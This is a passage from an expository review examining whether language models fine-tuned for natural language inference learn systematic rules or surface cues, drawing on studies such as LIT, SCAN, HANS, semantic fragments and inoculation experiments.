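Başar and colleagues tested the senses of modals instead of inferences, using models closer to those in LIT's experiment. They took the smaller version of RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, and recorded the vectors, or lists of numbers, that it uses to represent "may" in different sentences. They averaged the vectors for each sense over part of the data, then assigned every remaining occurrence to the sense whose average was closer. This method separated permission from possibility without error on 80 controlled sentences. It was right on 98% of about 1,000 sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, and on 85% of 32 remarks by mothers to small children. Much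 smaller models, trained on about five million words, were near chance on the controlled sentences.

RoBERTa had therefore already learned one of the distinctions that a systematic rule for "may" needs during pretraining. Fine-tuning could have built on this distinction to teach the rule, but the added pairs did not favour the rule over the cue. A model also does not necessarily apply such a distinction when it draws inferences. RoBERTa-large presumably separates the two senses at least as well, yet it did badly on LIT's "may" pairs without the added data.

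## What success on held-out combinations shows

Li and colleagues base their claim that RoBERTa had learned something systematic on held-out combinations, which are test items that join elements found in the training data but never together. For instance, the training data included pairs with mismatched tenses and pairs with it-clefts, and some of the test pairs had both. A model that has learned what each element contributes can work out the combination, which it could not do if it had only stored whole examples.

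### Systematicity and its levels

Such tests go back to 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". They called this systematicity, and explained it by saying that the two sentences share their parts and that each part makes "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs. They inferred that human thoughts are also built from reusable parts, and thought it very unlikely that a system without such structure would show the same abilities. Their claim was about how a mind represents its thoughts, but most tests of neural networks measure only behaviour, as Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. A network can behave systematically on a test for reasons other than having representations built from reusable parts.

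In 1994 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley turned the argument into something testable by distinguishing three levels, according to how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences:

- Weak systematicity covers new combinations of familiar words, as long as each word stays in a grammatical position that it had in training. A system trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" should cope with "Mary loves John".
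- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. The main clause and the embedded clause must each have a structure familiar from training, and each word in the embedded clause must have had the same position in some simple sentence.
- Strong systematicity covers words in positions that they never had in training, in simple or embedded clauses. Hadley considered this level the closest to what people can do.

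The best-known test of this kind for neural networks is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni published in 2018. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network has to translate each one into a sequence of actions, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. In one split, they chose the test commands at random, and in another, the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training. In a third, one word, such as "run", appeared in training only as a command on its own, and the network then had to translate commands like "run twice and jump".

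Vegner and colleagues place these divisions on Hadley's scale. The random division probably tests only the weak level. Even when Lake and Baroni withheld 98% of the commands, each test command without a conjunction occurred in training about eight times on average. The division by length requires at least quasi-systematicity, and the division with the isolated word comes close to testing the strong level. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) write in *CompoST* that Lake and Baroni's networks succeeded only when the test commands closely resembled the training commands. Later networks did well on SCAN, but Vegner and colleagues cite an argument that simple modelling tricks are enough to achieve this.

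### LIT's argument

Li and colleagues likened their own test to SCAN. They trained their models on single edits, then tested them on pairs that combined mismatched tenses with either an it-cleft or a passive. One such pair has "It is Alice who will be driving a car" as its premise and "It is Alice who was playing piano" as its hypothesis. They did not combine "may" with anything, so the results concern only tense. The argument runs as follows:

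- In training, the model saw mismatched tenses, it-clefts and passives only separately.
- It nevertheless gives the right label to most pairs that combine two of them.
- A model that had learned only a trick would not do so.
- The model has therefore learned something systematic.

These are the results on MNLI's matched genres:

| Combined edit | Number of test pairs | RoBERTa-large without added data | RoBERTa-large with added data | The three other models with added data |
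|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past premise, future hypothesis, both passive | 61 | 32.79% | 98.36% | 100% |
| Future premise, past hypothesis, both passive | 59 | 6.78% | 94.92% | 89.83–96.61% |
| Past premise, future hypothesis, both it-clefts | 288 | 34.38% | 87.50% | 76.39–91.67% |
| Future premise, past hypothesis, both it-clefts | 259 | 6.18% | 76.06% | 46.72–83.01% |

RoBERTa-large got 56 of 59 pairs right (94.92%) in one passive set and 60 of 61 in the other. These sets are so small that the 94.92% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 86% and 98%. Still, the table supports the claim that RoBERTa-large labels most combined pairs correctly. The evidence is less clear for BERT-base, the smallest model, which got fewer than half of the pairs in the last row right, although Li and colleagues reported similar results across all models.

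The claim that a model with only a trick would fail is the weak point. Li and colleagues gave a reason for a different claim, that a model with systematic knowledge would succeed. To go from there to "it succeeded, so its knowledge is systematic" is to infer "p" from "if p then q" and "q", which is not valid. The inference needs evidence that other models would fail, and its strength depends on how likely they are to fail:

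odds of rule against cue, after the test = odds before the test × p(high score | rule) / p(high score | cue)

If a model that uses a cue is as likely to get a high score as a model that uses a rule, the last fraction is 1 and the score does not change the odds. Psychologists have had the same problem with animals. Vegner and colleagues recall experiments in which animals seemed to understand the relations "same" and "different", until further work showed that some were responding to the amount of variety in a set of items.

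### A tense cue would pass

Suppose a model has learned to answer "neutral" whenever one sentence contains "will" and the other contains a past form such as "was". Clefts and passives keep these words, since "Alice will be driving a car" becomes "It is Alice who will be driving a car" or "A car will be driven by Alice". The cue therefore applies to every combined pair, and every pair is still neutral because clefts and passives preserve the label. The model would score 100% without having learned anything about how tense combines with other constructions.

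In SCAN, the right response to a new command is usually a new sequence of actions, so a network cannot produce it by repeating an answer it has learned. In LIT's test, by contrast, every new combination has the same one-word answer as every pair with mismatched tenses in the added data.

The results on passives are what one would expect whether the model learned a cue or a systematic rule for tense. RoBERTa-large scored 91.85% on pairs whose only edit was the passive, and higher on passive pairs that also had mismatched tenses. A pair with only the passive edit can have any of the three labels, so the model has to work out how the two sentences are related. When the tenses also differ, a model with either the cue or the rule can answer "neutral" without working that out.

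### What the drop on it-clefts means

The clefts are more informative, because neither explanation predicts the scores. On pairs with a future premise and a past hypothesis, RoBERTa-large made 2 mistakes in 221 when there was no other edit, and 62 in 259 when both sentences were also clefts. A cue based only on the presence of "will" and "was" would have worked equally well on both sets, and so would a rule about events at different times.

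Neither bad grammar nor wrong labels explain the drop. A majority of the annotators who checked LIT's sentences accepted between 92% and 100% of the tensed clefts, depending on the type, compared with 82% of the past passives and 98% of the future ones. Experts disagreed with about a quarter of LIT's label-changing edits, which is close to the share of clefts that the model got "wrong". But the model's predictions matched 99% of the labels on the uncombined pairs, which were labelled by the same rule, so the drop does not come from the model starting to reject wrong labels.

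The position of the tensed verb is a more promising explanation. In a cleft, the main verb of both sentences is "is", and the verbs whose tenses differ are in the clauses that begin with "who". The added pairs with mismatched tenses had no clefts, so the verbs that differed were normally the main verbs. On Hadley's scale, the passive pairs roughly test the weak level and the clefts the quasi-systematic one, although his levels fit a pretrained model badly. RoBERTa's pretraining data must have included many sentences of the form "It is Alice who will ...", but the model had not been trained on one in an NLI pair labelled neutral because of its tense. Still, it got three quarters of the cleft pairs with mismatched tenses right. If it had relied only on the main verb, it would have treated them as ordinary clefts and got almost all of them wrong.

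The numbers are easier to explain if the model learned several competing associations. In the added data, about 13,000 clefts kept their original label, against about 3,000 pairs for each order of tenses. Training may have taught the model both to answer "neutral" when the tenses differ and to give the same answer with a cleft as it would without one. In a combined pair, the first association would usually, but not always, determine the answer. The passives, with only 3,000 pairs, would interfere less, as they did. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. A test could check whether the model's wrong answers match the labels of the unedited pairs, or retrain the model with 3,000 clefts.

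All four models also did better on clefts with a past premise and a future hypothesis than on the reverse, by 9 to 30 percentage points. A rule about events at different times would apply equally to both orders. RoBERTa-large already had a 28-point gap in the same direction before training on the added data, and an 11-point gap remained afterwards, so its earlier association between a future hypothesis and the label neutral may still have been raising its score.

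Li and colleagues concluded from the difference between clefts and passives that the model had learned some transformations more systematically than others, which is reasonable as a description. Comparisons between models are less reliable because Li and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. RoBERTa-base did better than RoBERTa-large on MNLI's clefts, and on SNLI the larger BERT did better than both RoBERTa models.

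### Combinations that change the answer

A better test would use combinations whose answer a cue gets wrong. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, built one from verbs that introduce a clause. Some of these verbs, such as "know" and "realise", are veridical, which means that the clause has to be true: "Someone knows that a boy is playing" entails "A boy is playing". Others, such as "hope" and "believe", are not. Yanaka and colleagues used fifteen of each and trained BERT on two basic types of inference:

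- from a sentence with one of the verbs to the clause inside it, as in the example above;
- from that clause to another sentence, which may follow from it ("A kid is playing") or not.

They then tested BERT on the combined inference, from "Someone knows that a boy is playing" directly to "A kid is playing". Entailment is transitive, so the conclusion follows if both steps are valid. It does not follow if the verb is veridical but the second step is invalid.

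BERT had learned the basic inferences almost perfectly, with 99.2% on new examples of the first type and 100% on the second. These are its scores on the combinations in the set that used "and", "or" and "not" for the second step:

| Verb | Second step | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "know" type | valid | entailment | 100.0% |
| "know" type | invalid | no entailment | 0.4% |
| "hope" type | valid | no entailment | 99.4% |
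| "hope" type | invalid | no entailment | 99.5% |

The model was evidently answering by the verb alone. A model that does this gets three of the four rows right, or 75%, so the overall score of 75.7% is not a sign of partial success. The score in the second row was similarly low with more natural sentences, at 8.9%, and it stayed low when Yanaka and colleagues varied the main clause or flipped a tenth of the labels for the verbs.

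Crowd workers, who judged 960 of the natural items, did not have this trouble. Their majority answer was right for 98.8% of the items in the second row, but it matched the official label for only 44.9% of those in the third, because they often accepted that "a man is jumping" follows from "someone believed that a man is jumping". BERT gave the official label to all the natural items of this kind, so it followed the labelling rule more closely than people did, as with LIT's "may" pairs.

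Yanaka and colleagues then added examples of the missing kind, as LIT does. Once the training data included combinations made with four veridical verbs, BERT scored 100% on the whole test. They doubted that it had learned to chain the two steps, because accuracy also rose when they left the second type of basic inference out of the training data. They reasoned that a model that combined the steps would have needed both types.

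This reasoning is suggestive but not conclusive. BERT may have known from pretraining that a boy is a kid. The added combinations could also have taught it which second steps are valid. The 30,000 natural combinations consist of 1,000 sentence pairs under each of 30 verbs, so the added examples with four verbs may have included many of the pairs used in the test, along with their answers. The rise from 8.9% to 100% therefore doesn't establish what the model learned, and neither does LIT's.

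LIT's rules could produce a test of this kind for tense. The added pairs had "will" in only one sentence, either the premise or the hypothesis, and were always labeled neutral. If both sentences are in the future, as in "Alice will be driving a car" and "Alice will be playing piano", they contradict each other again. A model that compares the tenses would label this pair correctly, but one that reacts to "will" in either sentence would answer "neutral".

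### Known combinations in new sentences

BERT did better in an earlier experiment by much the same team. In *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) tested it on inferences with quantifiers, words such as "some" and "no" that express quantity. "Several small dogs ran" entails "Several dogs ran", because one can replace a phrase after "several" with a more general one. After "no", the replacement has to be more specific, so "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran". To judge whether one sentence entails the other, a model has to use both the quantifier and the change to the phrase.

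Yanaka and colleagues combined eight quantifiers with seven kinds of change. The smallest training set paired one quantifier with every change, and every quantifier with one change. After training on it, BERT got about 75% of the unseen combinations right, where guessing would give 50%. It got 100% when they added every change for one more quantifier like "several" and one more like "no". In this test, a high score on held-out combinations rules out a one-word cue.

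Success on held-out combinations does not show that the models had a general rule. Accuracy fell markedly when the test sentences began with an adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", although the adverb does not affect the inference. It also fell when the sentences began with a phrase such as "Near the shore", and when the change was in the object of the verb instead of the subject. Yanaka and colleagues suggested that the models tended to judge from the beginning of the sentences. If so, the models had learned how a quantifier and a change interact, but only for a quantifier in its usual place. RoBERTa's accuracy also fell on LIT's clefts, which move the important words away from their usual place.

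Embedded clauses caused more trouble. BERT models trained on sentences with at most one embedded clause scored 75.2% on sentences with two, 55.0% on sentences with three and 49.9% on sentences with four. In the reverse experiment, a model trained only on sentences with two embedded clauses scored 100% on new sentences of that kind. It scored 49.6% on sentences with none, such as "Some dogs ran", which would be trivial for a person who could follow the complicated ones.

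A test can also keep the structure and replace the vocabulary. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, trained four older types of network, without pretraining, on an artificial language with "all", "some", "not" and many nouns and verbs. On new arrangements of known words, the networks scored between 93% and 96%. Goodwin and colleagues then tested them with nouns and verbs they had never seen. A reader can tell that "All blickets wug" contradicts "Some blickets don't wug" without knowing what "blicket" or "wug" means. On pairs of exact opposites like this one, accuracy ranged from 24% to 91%, depending on the network. With nine times as much training data, the range was 74% to 86%, and accuracy still varied considerably between sets of invented words.

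These networks had not learned a fixed meaning for "all" and "some" that applied to any noun. Their scores of 93 to 96% on known words did not reveal this, and LIT's combined pairs are the same easier type of test because they use ordinary vocabulary. Invented words could also be used to test "may". For example, "The blicket may be wugging" entails "It is possible that the blicket is wugging", but a model that relied on LIT's cue would answer "neutral".

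### What the training data leave open

A model may fail such a test because its training data gave it no way to work out the right answers. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argued that a test is fair only if the training data determine those answers. They imagined a simple learner that knows the order in which the parts of a sentence combine. It records the output of each operation for each input it sees in training, then applies these records step by step to new sentences. They counted a training set as fair if this learner would get every new sentence in the test right.

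Their small example uses the logical operator "if ... then" (⇒) and negation (¬). A and B can each be true or false, which gives four sentences of the form A ⇒ B and four of the form A ⇒ ¬B. A fair training set must include ⇒ with all four combinations of true and false, and both values of B with and without negation. Four well-chosen sentences are enough, and the learner can work out the other four from them. If one of the combinations is missing, the data don't determine what the answer should be.

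By this standard, the 2021 experiment with "know" and "hope" was unfair. In training, the hypothesis that followed "Someone knows that ..." was always the clause itself, so "know" always appeared with the entailment label. There were no examples in which the verb implies that the clause is true but the clause does not entail the hypothesis, so BERT's reliance on the verb was consistent with all its training examples.

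Fu and Frank (2023), in *SETI*, measured how much it matters whether the training data shows how to combine the two steps. They used the same verbs with six pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models mostly did well on new combinations when they had seen how to combine the steps in training, but accuracy fell by 40 to 100 percentage points when they had not.

In one of the difficult settings, the training data paired "know" verbs only with valid second steps, where the answer is "entailment", and "hope" verbs only with invalid ones, where the answer is "no entailment". At least four rules fit these data. A model could answer "entailment" when the verb is a "know" verb, when the second step is valid, when both are true, or when at least one is true. The test contained the two missing combinations, for which the right answer is always "no entailment". The first two rules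 each get half of these right, the third gets all of them right, and the fourth gets none right. All six models scored about 50%.

Another setting closely parallels LIT. The models had seen verbs like "hope" only in examples without entailment, and they scored 100% on held-out combinations that paired those verbs with valid second steps. Fu and Frank did not count this as systematic, because a model can get every item right by answering "no entailment" whenever it sees one of these verbs. LIT's combined pairs have the same weakness, because the models had learned the right answer from one of the two elements and the other did not change it.

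The models recovered quickly when Fu and Frank gave them a few examples of the missing combinations. Most needed only one, two or four examples, matching the number of ways of combining that the test required, but BERT needed more. A model is unlikely to learn an entire rule of inference from one example, so the models probably already had most of what they needed, and the examples only had to favor one rule over the others. The recoveries after one and two examples are weak evidence for this, however, because all the test items in those settings have the answer "no entailment". A model that had only become more likely to give that answer would also have recovered. The recovery after four examples is stronger evidence because the test items in that setting include both answers.

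Whether a test is fair affects who is to blame for a failure, but not what the failure shows about the model. A model that answers "neutral" when "may" appears only in a side remark is consistent with LIT's added pairs, but it still lacks the rule for "may". A model that gets such a pair right must have drawn on something other than LIT's examples, most likely its pretraining. Two of Fu and Frank's models, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a relative of BERT), seem to have done this. They came close to solving a test like the 2021 one after seeing its two steps only separately.

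LIT's combined pairs, by contrast, seem to be a fair test. The training data showed that mismatched tenses make a pair neutral and that clefts leave the label unchanged, so a learner that applied one rule after the other would label every combined pair correctly. RoBERTa's mistakes on the clefts are therefore failures to combine rules it could have learned from that data.

Fair data did not guarantee success in Geiger and colleagues' own experiment either. They generated 500,000 training pairs that met their standard and also gave the networks the right answer for each part of a sentence. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54% on new pairs, where guessing gives 33%. Two networks that processed the premise and hypothesis together, following their grammatical structure, reached 80% and 90%. None of these networks was pretrained, and the results on SETI suggest that pretraining makes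 a large difference.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

In two studies from 2025 and 2026, larger models still had this problem. Schmidt and colleagues tested whether language models that have already seen all the parts of a database query can produce it from a question. One question might ask for the spouse of Marian Shields Robinson's child, and another for the person who is both Michelle Obama's spouse and Malia Obama's parent. Together they contain all the parts of a query for someone who is married to Robinson's child and is also Malia's parent.

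They made three datasets of 2,803 questions each, varying how large the parts in the training data were compared with the full questions. They tried prompting and fine-tuning with models of several sizes. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.45 when the training data included parts with up to three quarters of the links in the full query. It fell to 0.26 with parts of up to half the links, and 0.09 with parts of up to a quarter.

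Failure to combine explains only part of these results. Even when the prompt contained every part needed for the question, scores on the easiest dataset did not exceed 0.57, so the models also had difficulty with the task itself. Scores can also depend heavily on details of the output. Vegner and colleagues describe this effect in COGS, a test in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. When other researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made similar changes that preserved the meaning, the same models did much better on new structures. Test scores can therefore underestimate what a model has learned as well as overestimate it.

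Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, examined whether the method of training is part of the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning, which they call supervised, teaches a model to reproduce the correct output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers and receives a reward for the good ones. In Fu and Liu's version, it writes eight answers to each question, and each gets a reward *r* of 1 if it is exactly right and 0 if not. The training procedure then compares each answer with the other seven:

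Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the eight answers' rewards and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Answers with a positive Âᵢ become more probable and the others less so. The method does not work well from scratch, so Fu and Liu began with some supervised fine-tuning.

They used two openly available models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Besides SCAN and COGS, the tests included CFQ, in which models turn questions into database queries. The figures are the percentages of outputs that were exactly right:

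| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs than in training | 11.88 | 18.49 | 18.41 | 22.68 |
| SCAN, new combinations with "turn left" | 69.03 | 71.52 | 78.06 | 79.13 |
| COGS | 81.12 | 83.90 | 82.09 | 83.23 |
| CFQ, average of three divisions | 81.10 | 83.08 | 78.72 | 80.50 |

Reinforcement learning helped every time, though mostly by a few points. A version that gave partial credit for the right parts or the right structure had similar results overall. Models with billions of parameters still failed on more than three quarters of the longer SCAN commands after fine-tuning on some 17,000 commands, even though SCAN's language has only 13 words.

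Fu and Liu also found that the supervised models' wrong answers contained more three-token sequences that were frequent in the training data, which suggests that the models fell back on familiar fragments when a combination was new. On SCAN's longer outputs, the supervised model was right 11.0% of the time with one attempt, and the reinforcement-trained model 18.6%. With ten attempts, each model produced at least one right answer for 23.8% of the commands. Reinforcement learning therefore mainly made the model more likely to choose a right answer it could already produce over a familiar but wrong pattern. RoBERTa's mistakes on clefts may have a similar cause, if the pattern it learned from 13,000 ordinary clefts sometimes outweighed what it had learned about tense.

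Reinforcement learning would probably not help with LIT's added pairs, because a model that only reacts to "may" or "will" would get the same reward as one that understands the words.

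## Whether the learning carries over to other constructions and datasets

If fine-tuning only teaches a model to link the word "may" to the label neutral, the model should not improve on "Perhaps Alice is driving a car", which expresses the same possibility without "may". LIT's combined pairs could not test for this, because they used the same verb forms as the training data. Researchers have tested other features of language more strictly, by changing the construction, the vocabulary or the whole dataset between training and testing.

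### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Much of this work builds on a method that Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They start with a model that does well on an ordinary test set and badly on a challenge set, which is a test set designed to expose a weakness. They then train the model a little further on a small number of examples from the challenge set, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a little of a pathogen, and test it again on both sets. They distinguish three outcomes:

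- The model now does well on both sets. The original training data probably had a gap, which a few examples were enough to fill.
- Neither score changes. The weakness lies in the model, which cannot adapt even after seeing examples.
- The score on the original test falls. The model has fitted itself to something in the challenge set that conflicts with the original data, such as a different mix of labels or an artefact.

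Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two NLI models that predate BERT on examples from several challenge sets. In two of the sets, a fixed phrase was added to the end of every hypothesis, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". With 100 examples from either set, one of the models closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on MNLI and on the challenge set. Misspelt words remained a problem for both models however many examples they were trained on. On a set of numerical problems, the gap closed completely, in one case after 100 examples, but accuracy on MNLI fell substantially.

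A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, but it could label over 80% of the number problems correctly with three simple rules. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. Models that succeed with "and false is not true" may likewise have learned only to ignore the phrase, which is the same every time and never affects the answer. They could still mishandle "not" everywhere else.

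In LIT, accuracy on "may" rose to 99% and accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, which seems to point to a gap in the data. But Liu and colleagues warn that their method reveals little when nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, because the model can learn to give that label. They expected such a model to do worse on the original test. LIT's model would not have done worse even if it had learned only a cue, because it kept training on ordinary MNLI pairs, and the word "may" distinguished most of the added pairs from those.

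### Learning the dataset or the phenomenon

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) raised the broader objection that a model that does well after inoculation may have learned the peculiarities of one dataset rather than the phenomenon. To find out which, they built training and test sets that differed in one controlled respect at a time.

They studied two kinds of inference, the dative alternation and the comparison of numbers. In the dative alternation, "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him." In the comparison of numbers, if a marriage lasted more than 7 years, then it lasted more than 2 years, it cannot have lasted less than 5, and it may or may not have lasted 8. They took sentences from MNLI, replaced several phrases in each with empty slots, and had crowd workers suggest ways to fill them. A program then combined the suggestions into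 91,000 pairs for datives and 602,000 for numbers.

BERT fine-tuned on MNLI answered "entailment" to almost every dative pair. It got 99.9% of the entailments right but only 2.3% of the contradictions. In one contradiction, the premise is about lending Italy some land and the hypothesis is about lending Italy itself. After further training on 4,000 dative pairs, BERT got about 90% of the contradictions right. It needed more examples for numbers, but seemed to have learned them after about 10,000 pairs. By the standards of inoculation, both results indicate a gap in MNLI.

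The controlled tests confirmed this only in part:

| Difference between training and test | Dative alternation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences longer and more deeply nested | Clearly worse than after training on complex sentences | At most 3.2 points worse, after 3,000 examples |
| New main verb | Little difference | Not tested |
| New range of numbers | Not applicable | Below 70%, even after 20,000 examples |

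For the test in the last row, Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. The test sentences used the same templates as the training sentences, so only the numbers and some other words were new. Anyone who understands "more than" can apply it to 65 as easily as to 35. Rozen and colleagues suspected that BERT had mostly memorised which numbers are larger than which. The ordinary inoculation test could not reveal this because its training and test numbers came from the same range.

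BERT learned something more general about datives, since it extended what it learned to verbs it had not seen in that construction during the extra training. But it needed complicated examples to do well on complicated sentences. LIT's added pairs were mostly simple, so RoBERTa's 99% might not carry over to longer sentences.

### Eight fragments of logic

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2020) were more optimistic in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*. They generated eight semantic fragments, which are small, artificial parts of English with exact rules for what follows from what. Six covered basic logic (negation, lists joined by "and", quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparatives). The other two covered monotonicity inferences, such as from "All dogs danced" to "All poodles danced".

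They continued to train BERT on up to 3,000 examples per fragment. Because a model can easily lose its earlier abilities in the process, they trained many versions M with different settings and kept the one with the highest average score on the two tasks:

M* = the M that maximises ½ [ S_fragment(M) + S_original(M) ]

BERT's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 98.0% on the logic fragments and from 62.8% to 97.8% on monotonicity. Its accuracy on MNLI fell by an average of 1.3 points, while the two older models that Liu and colleagues studied lost 5.9 and 6.7 points on MNLI and learned the logic fragments less well.

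These results are stronger than LIT's in two ways. The fragments use all three labels, and in the logic fragments the names of people and places in the test did not occur in training. A link between one word and one label could not produce a score of 98%. A procedure tied to the templates still might. For "Dave has only visited Israel", three of the possible hypotheses are:

- "Dave didn't visit Israel": contradiction
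- "Dave didn't visit Russia": entailment
- "Bill didn't visit Israel": neutral

A model could label these by checking whether the person and the place match, ignoring "only". It would still be right when the names were new, but it would mislabel the neutral pair "Dave has visited Israel" followed by "Dave didn't visit Russia".

Richardson and colleagues found some evidence that the learning may not carry over. Models they trained only on the fragments, with no SNLI or MNLI pairs, mastered most of the fragments but scored below chance on ordinary NLI tests and on a hand-written set of examples covering many of the same points of logic. But BERT did well on monotonicity when the nouns and verbs were all new. The researchers considered it an open question how far such learning extends beyond the fragments.

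### Leaving out parts of HANS

HANS, the test set that McCoy and colleagues built to catch models relying on word overlap, allows a more direct test of transfer because it contains many constructions. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the templates. The other half are labeled "non-entailment", which covers both neutral pairs and contradictions.

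When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to MNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. To find out whether it had merely learned the 30 templates, they retrained it five times, leaving out six templates each time, and tested it on those six. These are some of the results:

| Template left out | Accuracy on entailments | Accuracy on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
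| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 100% | 97% |
| Relative clauses ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 100% | 84% |
| Adverbs ("Certainly ...", "Probably ...") | 96% | 84% |
| Passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 0% |

In each of the top three rows, BERT had seen neither the entailments nor the non-entailments of that type, and it got most of both right. A general bias against answering "entailment" could not produce this result, so what BERT learned from the other templates carried over.

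The passives were different because McCoy and colleagues left out the entailments in one run and the non-entailments in another. In each run, all the added passives had the same label, and BERT gave that label to every passive in the test. BERT got all the entailments right before augmentation, if only because of the overlap shortcut, but got all of them wrong after seeing added passives that were never entailments.

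The word "and" had a similar effect. In one run, the added sentences with "and" were all entailments, and BERT's accuracy on non-entailments with "and" fell from 39% to 8%. These results come from single runs, but they are the closest available evidence of how LIT's "may" pairs could have affected RoBERTa, since "may" also appeared with only one label in those pairs.

### Swapping subject and object

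Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, asked why BERT fails on HANS in the first place. They considered two hypotheses:

- According to the missed connection hypothesis, BERT already has the grammatical knowledge it needs from pretraining, but MNLI gives it little reason to use it. Among the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise, 2,158 support the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. If this is the problem, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should extend to others.
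- According to the representational inadequacy hypothesis, BERT lacks some of the knowledge. It would then need many examples of each construction, and training on one would do little for the rest.

Their most successful method was inversion. They took a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and made it the premise of a new pair. The new hypothesis was the same sentence with subject and object swapped, in this case "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled all such pairs as non-entailments, which is occasionally wrong, because "The buyer met the seller" does entail "The seller met the buyer". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI, and trained BERT 15 times with each number to average out chance variation.

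Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. On HANS, these were the average results with and without the 1,215 added pairs, for the templates that test the overlap shortcut:

| Construction | Non-entailments: without | with | Entailments: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 100% | – | – |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
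| Relative clause made into a sentence | – | – | 98% | 76% |
| "And" | 45% | 81% | 83% | 66% |
| Passives | 1% | 13% | 100% | 67% |
| All of the above | 28% | 73% | 96% | 77% |

The missed connection hypothesis predicts the gains on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and "and", since none of the added pairs was designed to teach these constructions. Adding just 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI's training set, produced most of the gain. Min and colleagues concluded that the added pairs had led BERT to use abstract knowledge of syntax. They thought the representational inadequacy hypothesis might hold for passives.

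They also shuffled the words of MNLI pairs at random and gave the pairs random labels, to test whether BERT only needed to learn that the words alone do not determine the answer. This did not significantly improve accuracy on the non-entailments.

### Did BERT only stop trusting overlap?

The right-hand columns of the table show that accuracy fell on every type of entailment, where word overlap points to the correct answer. BERT may simply have become less likely to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share their words, which would raise its score on the non-entailments even if it made no new use of grammar.

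A standard measure from psychology separates a change in willingness from a change in the ability to tell two kinds of item apart. Let H be the share of entailments that the model labels "entailment", and F the share of non-entailments that it wrongly gives the same label. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Under the usual assumptions, d′ stays the same if a model only becomes more cautious. For all the constructions together, H fell from 0.96 to 0.77 and F from 0.72 to 0.27, so d′ rose only from 1.17 to 1.35. The calculation is rough because it pools different constructions and many training runs, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from greater caution.

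This does not refute the missed connection hypothesis. A d′ above 1 before augmentation means that BERT could already partly distinguish the two kinds of pair, although its bias towards "entailment" hid this. A reduction in that bias alone also does not explain why the effect differed so much between constructions. After augmentation, BERT rejected 33% of the passives that were entailments but only 13% of those that were not. Reducing the bias alone would not make BERT reject valid inferences more often than invalid ones.

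A model would produce this pattern if it simply answered "non-entailment" whenever a noun had moved from one side of the verb to the other. This rule gives the right answer for every added pair and for HANS's non-entailments with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and "and". For example, "the banker" comes after "called" in "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and before it in "The banker called the tourists".

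The rule fails on passives. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", although both nouns keep their positions. In the passives that are entailments, the nouns swap positions. The only other entailments that the rule gets wrong are those where a relative clause becomes a sentence. Accuracy fell by 33 points on passives and 22 on these relative clause cases, compared with 10 to 17 on the types that the rule gets right.

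BERT did not follow this rule strictly, and Min and colleagues did not test it. But the rule would explain why the learning transferred, and why it did not transfer to passives, without assuming that BERT fully analyzed the sentences. It is more general than a one-word cue because it applies to any nouns and verbs, but it is not a systematic rule for working out who did what to whom. Researchers could test it with other constructions that move a noun without changing the meaning, such as "It was the banker who the actors called".

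When Min and colleagues added passive pairs to the training data instead of inverted ones, BERT got only 1% of HANS's non-entailed passives right, fewer than after inversion. But McCoy and colleagues had reached 100% by adding thousands of passives in HANS's format, so BERT could learn the distinction, at least within that format.

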